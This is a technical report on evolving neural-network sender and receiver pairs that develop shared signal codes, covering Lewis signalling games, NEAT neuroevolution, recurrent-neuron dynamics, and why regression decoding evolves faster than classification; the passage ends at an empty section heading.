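# How evolved neural senders and receivers come to share a vocabulary of signals, and what prevents it

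## What the two agents must do and what counts as agreement

For more than thirty years, researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in computer simulations, have evolved populations of agents that come to communicate without being given a code. Part of the motive is biological. Wagner, Reggia and colleagues pointed out in their review *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language* (2003) that communication leaves no meaningful fossil record. Building a simulation at least requires researchers to state what a theory of its origins assumes. The simplest version of the experiment has two agents, each a small neural network. One produces signals and the other interprets them. Selection acts on both, and they may or may not come to agree on what the signals mean.

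Lotito, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *A Signal-Centric Perspective on the Evolution of Symbolic Communication*, evolved networks on a task with five objects, numbered 1 to 5. The first network, the *sender*, receives an object's number and produces a signal, a series of ten numbers that can be drawn as a short wave. The second network, the *receiver*, gets only those ten numbers and has to name the object. The program goes through all five objects and counts the mistakes, and both networks get the same score from that count, so each depends on the other. A sender with five distinct signals may do worse than one that always emits the same signal, if its receiver matches every signal to the wrong object.

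In this report, an *object* is one of the things the sender may have to communicate, and a *signal* is what the sender puts on the channel. A *pair* is one sender and one receiver tested together. A *code*, or vocabulary, is the full assignment of signals to objects that both members of a pair use. Lotito and colleagues instead call an object a *concept*, meaning any idea or concrete thing that a population of agents has an interest in communicating. They define a *symbol* as "a social agreement on the representation of a concept", and a *vocabulary* as the concepts that the population shares, or should come to share, together with their symbols. They assume that concepts and symbols match one to one.

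On this definition, a wave becomes a symbol for object 3 only when a sender reliably emits it for object 3 and a receiver also takes it for object 3. Its shape alone doesn't make it a symbol. (Whether even agreement between sender and receiver is enough is disputed.) But the experiment tests less than the word "social" suggests. Lotito and colleagues evolved twenty senders and twenty receivers side by side, and stopped as soon as any one pair got through all the objects without a mistake. The other thirty-eight networks might have been using quite different codes at that point, or none. Agreement here therefore means agreement within one pair, and a community-wide language would require more. The networks also had nothing to do except communicate. Lotito and colleagues say they meant to force communication in this way, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would arise among agents that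 also had other tasks.

### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described a similar but simpler task in his book *Convention* (1969). *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2009) describes it as a game in which nature picks one of *N* states at random. The sender sees the state and chooses one of *N* signals; the receiver sees the signal and chooses one of *N* acts. Exactly one act is right for each state. If the receiver picks it, both players get a payoff of 1, and otherwise both get 0. The two networks do nearly the same thing, with objects as the states and answers as the acts. But Lewis's players choose from a fixed list of signals, whereas a sender network can emit any series of ten numbers that its weights and wiring allow, so a pair of networks has to settle what the signals are as well as what they stand for.

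A game with two objects, two signals and two answers fits in a four-by-four table. The sender has four possible strategies because it can choose either signal for each object, and the receiver has four because it can choose either answer for each signal. Each cell gives the average payoff when the two objects are equally likely, which is the same for sender and receiver.

| | Receiver 1: signal 1 → answer 1, signal 2 → answer 2 | Receiver 2: signal 1 → answer 2, signal 2 → answer 1 | Receiver 3: always answer 1 | Receiver 4: always answer 2 |
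|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender 1:** object 1 → signal 1, object 2 → signal 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **Sender 2:** object 1 → signal 2, object 2 → signal 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Sender 3:** always signal 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **Sender 4:** always signal 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Of the sixteen pairings, only Sender 1 with Receiver 1 and Sender 2 with Receiver 2 are perfect. These pairs use opposite codes and do equally well. Swapping their receivers gives the worst results in the table. Sender 1 gives a different signal for each object and Receiver 2 gives a different answer to each signal, so all the information gets through, but every answer is wrong. Both agents would do better if they ignored the channel. Whether Sender 1 is a good sender therefore depends on which receivers it meets, and selection has to overcome this difficulty when it scores senders and receivers.

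Lewis treated the choice between such codes as a coordination problem. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* explains that in such a problem, two or more agents each choose a behaviour, and all of them benefit if their choices match, as when drivers choose which side of the road to drive on. In Lewis's own solution, rational agents settle on a convention through common knowledge, which means that everyone knows certain facts, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on without end. Networks with a handful of neurons have no such knowledge, but the game does not require rational players. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts how the philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice in the game with natural selection, or sometimes a simple form of learning.

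Reshuffling the signals in the same way for sender and receiver turns one perfect code into another, so there are *N*! perfect codes for *N* objects: 2 for two objects, 6 for three and 120 for five. The number of failures grows much faster. Each side has *N*^*N* strategies, so five objects allow 3,125 senders and as many receivers, which makes nearly ten million pairings. About one in 81,000 of these is perfect, compared with one in eight in the table above. Real networks are not equally likely to adopt every strategy, so we cannot use this figure to predict how long evolution will take. It does suggest that the search can be hard even when there are many perfect codes to find.

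Lewis called a combination of strategies that identifies every object correctly a *signalling system*. A pair is at an equilibrium when neither member could do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. The table contains four equilibria that are not signalling systems, each combining Sender 3 or 4 with Receiver 3 or 4. The sender always emits the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing about the object from it. The receiver gives the same answer whatever the signal, so the sender would gain nothing by varying it. This is *pooling*, and it yields the same score as a blind guess. A change by one side alone leaves both scores unchanged in pooling, whereas in a signalling system it lowers them.

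With three or more objects, there can also be *partial pooling*, in which the sender uses the same signal for some of the objects, so the receiver cannot tell them apart. Skyrms (2008) gives an example in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*. The sender uses signal 3 for object 1 and signal 1 for both object 2 and object 3, leaving signal 2 unused. The receiver gives answer 1 to signal 3 and answer 3 to anything else, so it is right about objects 1 and 3 but wrong about object 2. If only the sender changes, and uses signal 2 for object 2, the receiver still gives answer 3. If only the receiver changes, and gives answer 2 to signal 1, it gains object 2 but loses object 3. Communicating all three objects takes a change by both agents, and the first change brings no gain until the second is made, which is why a partly shared code can persist under selection.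 In networks, a sender may emit slightly different waves for two objects, but if the receiver gives both the same answer, they are still pooled for the purpose of communication.

### Evolving networks instead of training them

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) defines *neuroevolution* as optimising those weights with an evolutionary algorithm. The process usually starts with a population of networks with random weights. A program runs each network on the task, gives it a score, called its *fitness*, and discards the low scorers. The remaining networks produce offspring that inherit their weights with small random changes, often after some mixing of two parents' weights. Most changes do harm or make no difference, but selection keeps the few that help.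 After tens or thousands of generations, the population may contain a network that does the task. Some methods, including the one Lotito and colleagues used, also change the networks' wiring.

Gradient descent, the method behind most of today's neural networks, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and by how much, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. This requires an error that varies smoothly with the weights. A count of mistakes changes in jumps, such as from three to two, so anyone who wants a gradient must use a smoother measure instead. Neuroevolution can use the count itself, but the count is a poor guide. Three mistakes out of five give no hint of which weight to change, or even whether the fault lies in the sender or the receiver. Where both approaches are available, gradient descent usually works better,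 and *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* acknowledges that gradient methods for learning from reward give today's strongest results in fields from robot locomotion to the fine-tuning of language models. Gradients could be used on the signalling task too. Lotito and colleagues describe an earlier method by Foerster and colleagues (2016) that passes the gradient back from receiver to sender, so that the receiver's error directly corrects the sender's signal. But Lotito and colleagues were interested in how communication could have evolved in living things, where this method would not apply, since no gradient passes from one animal's brain to another's.

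### From simulated organisms to deep learning

Bruce MacLennan ran one of the first experiments of this kind. In *Synthetic Ethology* (1992), he gave each machine in a population of simple machines a private situation, set at random, that no other machine could detect. The machines shared one space that held a single symbol at a time. A machine could reliably match its behaviour to another's situation only if the other left a symbol that depended on that situation. To test whether the machines were communicating, MacLennan used the ethologist Gordon Burghardt's definition, under which a signal counts as communication if the response to it brings some advantage to the signaller or its group. An experimenter can therefore block the channel and see whether fitness suffers. When MacLennan and Burghardt made this comparison in 1993, fitness rose about 26 times faster with communication permitted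 than with it suppressed, according to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography. In the same years, Gregory Werner and Michael Dyer evolved signals between simulated mates.

By 2003, Wagner and colleagues had tabulated 24 such studies in which the agents did little besides exchange simple signals. Most were games of encoding and decoding much like Lewis's. Levin (1995), for example, wrote each agent's encoder and decoder into its genome as two tables of numbers. In most conditions the population settled on a single mapping between four internal states and four signals, though adding more states and signals slowed it down. Hutchins and Hazlehurst (1995) used neural networks that learned within their lifetimes instead of evolving, and a group of six came to share a distinct signal for each of twelve scenes showing phases of the moon. Wagner and colleagues concluded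 that, in the simplest settings, a shared system can readily evolve or agents can learn one, so this was already established when Lotito and colleagues began.

Deep learning researchers took up the problem in about 2016, with much larger networks and natural images. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built what they call a variation of Lewis's game. Sender and receiver see the same two pictures, but only the sender knows which is the target, and it sends one symbol from a list of 10 or 100. The networks learned only from the reward for picking the target, and nearly all versions succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time. One type of sender, which had no built-in tendency to compare the two pictures feature by feature, used just two symbols however many it had available, while another used up to 58 and scored almost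 the same.

Very different codes can earn a high score. The five-object task is stricter because the receiver sees no candidates, so it can be right every time only if it gets five signals it can tell apart. But even a perfect score there doesn't show whether the signals differ in height or in shape, or how far apart they are. Lotito and colleagues observed that few earlier studies had analysed the systems that evolved, especially the signals and their connection to symbols. That seems slightly unfair to earlier work on codes in general, since Lazaridou and colleagues had measured how well their networks' symbols lined up with categories such as weapons and mammals. The criticism holds for the signals themselves, because a symbol from a fixed list has no shape to examine, and only one of the 24 studies in the 2003 table used a recurrent network, whose internal state carries over from one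 moment to the next. In their 2021 experiment, Lotito and colleagues drew the waves of the best pair at successive generations, plotted each wave as a point to show the distances between signals, and sorted the finished codes from many runs into families by the shape of their waves.

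## How the networks turn an object into a signal and back

In Lotito and colleagues' system, the sender receives each object as a single number. The input for object number *i* is *i*/|*V*|, where |*V*| is the number of objects, so the five possible inputs are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The sender then puts one sample of a wave on the channel at each of ten time steps, and the receiver takes in the samples one at a time through a single input.

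The sender starts with one input, one output neuron and nothing in between. The receiver starts the same way, except that in some versions of the task it has several outputs. The networks evolve through NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that can add neurons and connections as evolution goes on. Lotito and colleagues also allowed it to add loops, which feed a neuron's state back into itself. One neuron on each side is enough to show much of what a pair can do, and it keeps the arithmetic easy. The worked examples below are simplified, with weights chosen for convenience rather than taken from networks that evolved in the experiment.

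### One neuron over ten steps

Both agents are continuous-time recurrent neural networks (CTRNNs), whose neurons have states that change over time. Researchers still evolve communicating agents of this kind, as in *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (Nunley, 2026), where pairs of agents call to each other to survive a predator. Those agents also hear their own calls. The sender in the five-object task receives no input from its own signal, so any feedback has to run through connections inside the network.

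Lotito and colleagues built their program on neat-python, an open-source library for NEAT, and their equation for a neuron is the one in neat-python's *Continuous-time recurrent neural network implementation*:

τᵢ · dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + fᵢ(βᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ)

Here *i* numbers neurons, not objects. The neuron's state is yᵢ, and dyᵢ/dt is its rate of change. The weight wᵢⱼ belongs to the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and the sum runs over every neuron or input that feeds neuron *i*, which may include the neuron itself. The bias βᵢ is a constant added to this sum. The activation function fᵢ converts the total into a target value, and the state moves towards that target. The larger the time constant τᵢ, the more slowly the state moves and the further it lags behind the neuron's inputs.

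A computer cannot follow a continuous change exactly, so the program moves the state forward in steps, by a rule known as the forward Euler method:

yᵢ(t + Δt) = yᵢ(t) + Δt · dyᵢ/dt

Lotito and colleagues set the step Δt to 1. If the time constant is also 1, the old state cancels out and only the target remains:

yᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(βᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t))

Suppose a sender has one neuron whose activation function is the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. The neuron starts at 0 and has a time constant of 1. Its drive, *u*, is the bias plus the weighted input. With a weight of 1 and no bias, object 3 gives *u* = 0.6. If the input stays the same for all ten steps, the shape of the wave depends only on the weight of the neuron's connection to itself.

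| Self-weight | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Heading towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no self-connection) | u | u | u | u | u |
| 0.5 | u | 1.5u | 1.75u | 1.875u | 2u |
| −0.5 | u | 0.5u | 0.75u | 0.625u | u/1.5, about 0.67u |

Without a self-connection, the signal is constant. With a self-weight of 0.5, the neuron adds half its last state to the drive *u* at every step, so the signal climbs quickly at first and then flattens out. With −0.5, it subtracts half its last state, and the signal zigzags with shrinking swings. For any self-weight *a* between −1 and 1, the signal settles at *u*/(1 − *a*). With a self-weight of 1, the signal grows by *u* at every step and reaches 10*u* by the tenth. With a self-weight of 2, it reaches 1,023*u* by the tenth step.

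Every sample in each row is a multiple of *u*, so this sender has one wave shape and varies only its size. Without a bias, object 5 gets the same wave as object 3, scaled up by two-thirds. More neurons would allow more elaborate shapes, but as long as they all use the identity function, each sample changes by a fixed amount from one object to the next, so the signals for the objects are evenly spaced and in order.

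In the library's older code, the function that advances the network returns the state from one step earlier (neat-python, *Source code for ctrnn*), which affects the drawings of such waves. A program that reads one output per step would record 0 as the first sample and each later value one place late. That would fit the most common type of wave in the experiment, which Lotito and colleagues describe as becoming constant at the first time step.

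### Did the time constants evolve?

The equation gives each neuron its own time constant, but evolution probably could not adjust them. Lotito and colleagues list no time constant among their main parameters. According to neat-python's *Migration Guide*, all neurons in a network shared one fixed time constant until version 2.0 of the library, in 2026. Since then, each neuron can have its own, and evolution can change it. Unless Lotito and colleagues rewrote that part of the library, their networks had a single time constant throughout.

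Sharing one time constant across all neurons is a serious handicap on some tasks. The developers of neat-python compared shared and individually evolved time constants on predicting one coordinate of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. With suitable inputs, the correlation between prediction and truth was 0.51 to 0.61 with a shared time constant and 0.78 to 0.84 with individual ones. They attribute the difference to the mix of fast and slow changes in such tasks, for which a single time constant has to be a compromise.

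The signalling task doesn't require this, because a constant signal is enough to solve it. A self-connection can also produce much of the same effect as a time constant. For example, the state of an identity neuron with a time constant of 2 and no self-connection goes through ½*u*, ¾*u*, ⅞*u* and so on towards *u*. A neuron with a time constant of 1, a self-weight of 0.5 and half the drive behaves identically. Since NEAT can add the self-connection, the shared time constant probably did little to limit the pairs. It may even have helped them avoid instability. With a step of 1, a neuron with a time constant of 0.5 and no self-connection alternates between 2*u* and 0 forever, and with a time constant of 0.1 its distance from the target grows ninefold at every step.

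The choice of step also makes "continuous-time" a slightly misleading name. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) and *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) point out that an Euler step of 1 turns such an equation into an ordinary recurrent network, which jumps from one state to the next. Lotito and colleagues warn that these "vanilla" networks may not give similar results, but they were already using one if their time constant was 1, which is now the library's default.

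### Reading the wave back

The simplest receiver is also a single identity neuron with a time constant of 1. Without a self-connection it has no memory, so its state at each step is its bias plus its weight times the latest sample. If the sender emits a constant 0.6 for object 3, a receiver with a weight of 5 and no bias has a state of 3 at every step, including the last. The same receiver turns 0.2 into 1, 0.4 into 2, 0.8 into 4 and 1 into 5. This pair has a perfect code, and nine of the ten samples are redundant.

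Rising waves are no harder to read. With a self-weight of 0.5, the tenth sample is about 1.998*u*, so a receiver with a weight of 2.5 ends on 2.997 for object 3. Other waves require memory. A sender with a self-weight of −1 alternates between *u* and 0, and its tenth sample is 0 whatever the object, so a receiver that retains only the latest sample cannot recover the object. A receiver with a self-weight of 1 adds up the ten samples and can recover the object from their total, 5*u*.

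Lotito and colleagues compute the score after the ten-step window closes, but their paper doesn't specify whether the receiver's final state is its answer. It also doesn't give the rule for counting a number like 2.997 as object 3. The rule matters because a program that required exactly 3 would mark nearly every evolved receiver wrong. The obvious choice is to round to the nearest whole number. The calculations below assume this rule and take the receiver's state at the last step as its answer.

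### The four settings

A receiver with one output that stands for the object's number performs *regression*. Lotito and colleagues also tried *classification*, where the receiver has a separate output for each object and the largest output is its answer. They tested each method on both an *unlimited* channel, where the sender's samples can take any value, and a *limited* one, where the samples must stay between 0 and 1.

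| Setting | Sender's activation function | Receiver's outputs | Receiver's activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, unlimited | identity | 1 | identity |
| Regression, limited | sigmoid | 1 | identity |
| Classification, unlimited | identity | one per object | sigmoid, then softmax |
| Classification, limited | sigmoid | one per object | sigmoid, then softmax |

They expected decoding by classification to handle noise better. Decoding by regression interested them because it resembles counting, which children master in their first three or four years. They also expected a limited channel to be harder, since the signals have to share a narrow range without overlapping.

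The *sigmoid* is an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The version in neat-python's *Overview of builtin activation functions* is 1/(1 + e^(−5z)), where *z* is the neuron's summed input. The factor of 5 makes it steeper than the textbook version, so it flattens out sooner. A one-neuron sender with a weight of 1 and no bias gives the five objects constant signals of 0.73, 0.88, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. These signals all differ, but no receiver that multiplies by a weight and adds a bias can turn them into outputs that round to the right answers. A weight large enough to separate the outputs for objects 2 and 5 would put those for objects 1 and 2 too far apart.

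Changing only the sender's bias, from 0 to −0.6, solves the problem. The signals become 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, and a receiver with a weight of 5 and a bias of 0.5 turns them into 1.10, 1.84, 3.00, 4.16 and 4.90. So a limited channel can carry signals for five objects, but the sender has to place them on the steep part of the curve. On an unlimited channel, the starting point and spacing of the signals hardly matter as long as the receiver's weight and bias match them.

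*Softmax* rescales the outputs of a classification receiver into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that they look like probabilities. It preserves their order, so it never changes the answer. Because the sigmoid has already confined each output to the range from 0 to 1, the highest probability softmax can give any one of five objects is about 0.40, even if the receiver is always right.

### Why one output is easier to evolve than five

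In the unlimited regression setting, sender and receiver are both linear, and the receiver only has to undo what the sender did. Suppose neither has a bias or a self-connection. The sender multiplies its input by one weight and the receiver multiplies the result by another, so the answer for object *i* is the product of the two weights times *i*/5. The code is perfect when that product is 5, as with weights of 1 and 5, 2 and 2.5, or −1 and −5. A sender with a weight of 2 doesn't work with a receiver with a weight of 5, because the answers come out as 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 instead of 1 to 5, but changing either weight alone could fix this.

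Selection can also find its way there by degrees. This is what happens to the answers as the product of the two weights grows:

| Product of weights | Receiver's output for objects 1 to 5 | After rounding | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2, 4.0 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 4.25 | 0.85, 1.7, 2.55, 3.4, 4.25 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2 |
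| 4.4 | 0.88, 1.76, 2.64, 3.52, 4.4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |

The number of mistakes changes in jumps, but here it can fall gradually. A mutation that makes either weight a little larger can correct the answer for one object without spoiling another, and the next such mutation can correct one more. The target is also fairly wide, since any product of the weights between 4.5 and 5.5 gives a perfect score. It narrows as the number of objects grows, because the same relative error shifts the answer for object 20 four times as far as the answer for object 5.

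A classification receiver has a separate line to adjust for each object. Suppose the sender's signal is one constant number *s* that happens to equal the object's number: 1 for object 1, 2 for object 2 and so on. The receiver should pick the object *k* whose number is nearest to *s*, so it should minimize the squared distance (*s* − *k*)² = *s*² − 2*ks* + *k*². The term *s*² is the same for every object, so the nearest object is the one with the largest value of 2*ks* − *k*². For each *k* this is a straight line in *s*, with slope 2*k* and bias −*k*². *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) uses the same expansion to show that choosing the nearest of several points amounts to comparing linear outputs, and a lemma in *From Link Prediction to Linear Community Detection* (2026) proves a version of this result for classifying the nodes of a network.

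For *s* = 3 the five outputs are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, so output 3 is the largest. It remains the largest until *s* passes 3.5, when output 4 becomes larger. The receiver needs ten numbers, five slopes and five biases, while the regression receiver needs only a weight and a bias.

The right value for each of those ten numbers also depends on the others. If a mutation lowers the bias of output 3 from −9 to below −10, outputs 2 and 4 both exceed it at *s* = 3, and the pair fails on object 3. If the mutation instead raises the bias above −8, output 3 also wins at *s* = 2 and *s* = 4, and the pair fails on objects 2 and 4. When the signals rise from object 1 to object 5, a receiver of this kind can be perfect only if its slopes also rise from output 1 to output 5. Five slopes drawn independently from the same distribution fall into that order one time in 120, and even then the biases may be wrong.

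The classification receiver needs slightly fewer than ten numbers. Adding the same line to all five outputs changes nothing, so it could hold one output at zero and use eight numbers. Multiplying all the outputs by the same positive factor also changes nothing. But the gap is still large, and it grows with the vocabulary, because each further object adds a slope and a bias while the regression receiver still has two numbers. This fits the experiment, in which regression took far fewer generations than classification.

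A smaller problem is that the sigmoid on the receiver's outputs can create ties. Double-precision arithmetic rounds the library's sigmoid to exactly 1 when the summed input is above about 7.4. With the slopes and biases above, outputs 4 and 5 have summed inputs of 24 and 25 when *s* = 5, so they tie at 1. Dividing all ten slopes and biases by 10 removes the tie. A classification receiver therefore needs lines in the right arrangement and at a suitable scale, and on an unlimited channel the sender can easily push the outputs out of that scale by sending larger signals.

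A UT Austin course reading on neuroevolution describes the same difficulty more generally, explaining that neural networks are naturally good at outputs that change gradually with their inputs, but that hard switches are difficult to establish. It suggests replacing the sigmoid with functions that respond only to a small region of the input. The library has one, the bell curve e^(−5z²). With a weight of 1 and a bias of −*k*, output *k* would peak when *s* equals *k* and fall below 0.01 one unit away. Moving one output's peak would not affect the other outputs, and if the weights stayed at 1, only the receiver's five biases would need to evolve. Some of the difficulty of classification in this experiment may therefore come from the sigmoid.

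Regression also benefits from the way the task numbers its objects. Lotito and colleagues assume an order that all the agents share. The sender's input grows with the object's number, and the receiver has to output that number, so a sender that merely passes its input along already produces a signal that rises with the correct answer. If the correct answers for objects 1 to 5 were instead 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, no straight line would come close to all five, and a linear pair would fail however long it evolved. A classification receiver would need the same ten numbers as before, attached to different outputs. For objects with no natural order, such as a leopard, a snake and an eagle, the advantage of regression could disappear or reverse.

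Another of their experiments partly answers this objection. It described each object by three yes-or-no properties, so the sender's input no longer rose with the object's number. With five objects and an unlimited channel, both kinds of decoding reached a perfect score in every run, and regression was still faster. However, the receiver's answer was still a position in a fixed list, so the experiment removed the ordering only from the sender's input.

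## How pairs are bred, scored and measured

Lotito and colleagues kept their 20 senders and 20 receivers in separate populations, each evolved by its own run of NEAT. The two populations interacted only during testing. In every generation, the program tested all 400 sender-receiver pairs once on each object. With five objects, that made 2,000 signals per generation.

### One generation

A pair's *error count* is the number of objects that the receiver gets wrong. The pair's fitness is the same number with a minus sign, so that a higher score is better:

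fitness = −Σ [object sent ≠ object received]

The sum runs over all the objects, and the bracket is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. With five objects, fitness lies between −5 and 0. Every network takes part in 20 pairs and so collects 20 scores, of which it keeps only the best. A smaller example, with invented error counts, shows how this works:

| | Receiver A | Receiver B | Receiver C | Sender's fitness |
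|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender A** | 4 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| **Sender B** | 2 | 5 | 4 | −2 |
| **Sender C** | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| **Receiver's fitness** | −2 | −1 | −3 | |

Sender A and Receiver B make one mistake together, so both get −1. Sender A's mistakes with the other two receivers don't lower its score, though they would if the program averaged its results across receivers. Sender C always sends the same signal, so each receiver gets only one object right with it. The top score is always the same in both populations because the best pair has one member in each.

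Each run of NEAT then chooses parents within its own population, and their mutated offspring make up most of the next generation. This goes on until some pair reaches a fitness of 0 or 10,000 generations have passed, by which point the program has tested four million pairs. (A population that goes 50 generations without improving starts again from random networks.)

There are only six possible scores, so at least four of the 20 senders always share a score, and such ties can break up good pairs. Lotito and colleagues set NEAT to carry the best individual over unchanged, but the sender and receiver runs do this separately. Suppose Sender A scores −1 with Receiver B, and Sender D scores −1 with Receiver E. If A and E are carried over, both pairs lose a member, and the best score may fall in the next generation. This can't happen when one pair scores higher than all the others, because its members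 are then the only networks with the top score.

### How NEAT changes a network

Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced NEAT in 2002, in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*. A NEAT genome is mainly a list of connections. Each entry records the two connected neurons, the connection's weight, whether it is on or off, and an *innovation number*, which identifies the mutation that first produced the connection.

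The first networks are small, so evolution starts with few weights to adjust. Two kinds of mutation then add structure. One connects two unconnected neurons with a random weight. The other places a new neuron in the middle of an existing connection. It turns the old connection off, gives the connection into the new neuron a weight of 1, and gives the connection out of it the old weight. Stanley and Miikkulainen chose these weights to disturb the network as little as possible. In a CTRNN whose time constant and time step are both 1, the new neuron still delays the signal by one step. If it is an identity neuron without a bias, it passes its input on unchanged, so a sender's wave starts late but keeps its form.

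Networks with different wiring are hard to combine. Suppose two parents use the same three hidden neurons, one in the order A, B, C and the other in the order C, B, A. The parents behave identically, but a child that takes its first neuron from the second parent and the rest from the first gets C, B, C and has no A. Stanley and Miikkulainen discuss this problem, known as *competing conventions*, and address it with innovation numbers, or historical markings. Each new connection gets the next number in a running count, and all its descendants keep that number, so two connections with the same number must have the same origin. When two networks mate, the child takes each shared connection from either parent at random and the unshared ones from the fitter parent.

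A new neuron or connection usually lowers fitness until its weights have had time to adjust, and selection could remove it before then. NEAT therefore sorts networks into *species*, which compete mainly among themselves. It measures the distance between two networks as

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

*E* and *D* count the connections that only one of the two networks has. *E* counts those with innovation numbers beyond the other network's range, and *D* counts those within it. *N* is the number of connections in the larger network, or 1 if both are small, and *W* is the average difference between the weights of shared connections. Stanley and Miikkulainen usually set c₁ and c₂ to 1 and c₃ to 0.4. A network joins a species if its distance from that species' representative is less than 3. NEAT then divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, which stops a successful species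 from taking over the population.

Dividing a network's fitness by the size of its species makes sense only for positive scores. In a species of ten, a fitness of −4 would become −0.4, which is higher than the −1 of a much better network that is alone in its species. A program that uses negated error counts as fitness therefore has to add a constant to make the scores positive before dividing.

Dividing a population into species helps protect new wiring but does little to protect new codes. A one-neuron sender with a weight of 1 and another with a weight of −1 emit opposite signals. A regression receiver with a weight of 5 gets every object right with the first sender and every object wrong with the second. Yet the distance between the two senders is only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so with the usual settings they can belong to the same species. Innovation numbers don't help either, because they line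 up the parts of networks within one population and do nothing to make senders follow the same convention as receivers.

Lotito and colleagues' settings differ a good deal from the original ones:

| | Original NEAT, most experiments | Five-object experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 150 | 20 senders and 20 receivers |
| Probability of adding a connection | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Probability of adding a neuron | 0.03 | 0.2 |
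| Probability of deleting a connection | no deletions | 0.5 |
| Probability of deleting a neuron | no deletions | 0.2 |

Wiring changes about ten times as often in the five-object experiment, and networks can shrink as well as grow. This is risky for very small networks, because a sender with only one connection between its input and output can lose it, after which it emits the same signal for every object. One neuron on each side can solve the basic regression task, so much of the new structure there is probably unnecessary.

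Stanley and Miikkulainen also used a finer score when they tested NEAT on XOR, a task in which the network should output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Solving it requires a hidden neuron. NEAT succeeded in all 100 runs, after 32 generations on average. They based the score on the distance between each output and the right answer, so a nearly correct network scored better than one that was far off. With an error count, a regression receiver that outputs 2.4 for object 3 loses as much as one that outputs 40. A score based on distance might well have sped up regression further, but it would have made regression and classification harder to compare, because each would have needed its own score.

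### Who has to agree with whom

When any sender can be paired with any receiver, a network can get a better partner without changing. For example, in the unlimited regression setting, one pair of one-neuron networks might have a sender weight of 1 and a receiver weight of −5, while another has a sender weight of −1 and a receiver weight of 5. Both pairs get every object wrong, but swapping the receivers makes both perfect, since 1 × 5 and −1 × −5 both equal 5. Lotito and colleagues' program would find the two perfect pairs in a single generation.

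The drawback is the number of tests. In *Emergence of Leadership in a Group of Autonomous Robots*, each of four robots in a team comes from its own population of 20, so testing every team would take 160,000 tests. Instead, each of 20 trials used one randomly drawn member of each population, which meant a good controller could easily miss the teammates that suited it. Another way to limit the number of tests is to give every controller the same partner. In *Evolutions of communication*, a course paper from Swarthmore College, each controller is paired with the previous generation's best controller from the other robot's population. The students chose not to keep older champions as partners, because an older champion might communicate well but attach different meanings to the numbers it sent.

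A single genome can also serve both roles, as it did in Levin's 1995 simulation. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved two simulated robots this way. Both run the same network and search for a patch of food they can detect only by driving over it. Each can send a one-bit signal, and the other perceives which direction it comes from. Selection acts on the average time the two spend on the food. In the five-object task, a shared genome would cut the number of tests from 400 to 20, because each sender would meet only its own receiver. It wouldn't guarantee communication, though. In one of Montes-Gonzalez's three runs in the standard arena, the robots never signalled and did just as well as those in the other two runs.

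A shared genome doesn't keep a sender with its receiver either if parents exchange genes. Suppose one parent has a sender weight of 1 and a receiver weight of 5, and the other has −1 and −5. Within each parent, the sender and receiver communicate perfectly. But a child that takes each weight from a random parent has a 50% chance of getting 1 with −5 or −1 with 5, in which case its receiver misreads every signal from its sender.

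Relatedness matters for another reason when the partners' interests differ. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes robots that could help each other to their own disadvantage. They evolved to help often when they always worked with their own clones, but hardly at all when their partners were random. In the five-object task, a sender and a receiver get the same score from their test even if they are unrelated, so neither gains by misleading the other.

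Pairs could also reproduce as a unit, with each new sender paired with the offspring of its parent's receiver. Then a pair with weights of 1 and 5 would never mix with one that has −1 and −5. But the two failing pairs that needed only to swap receivers would have to find a solution by mutation instead, and nothing would push different pairs towards the same code.

Experiments with agents that learn instead of evolving suggest what such lasting partnerships might produce. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two agents that both sent and received messages while collecting items on a grid. The agents succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time with each other, but only 6.5 per cent of the time with copies of themselves. Each had learned to understand its partner's messages but not its own. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural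 Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) found that in a population of 100 agents, success fell when agents stayed longer with each partner before moving on.

### Errors, success and chance

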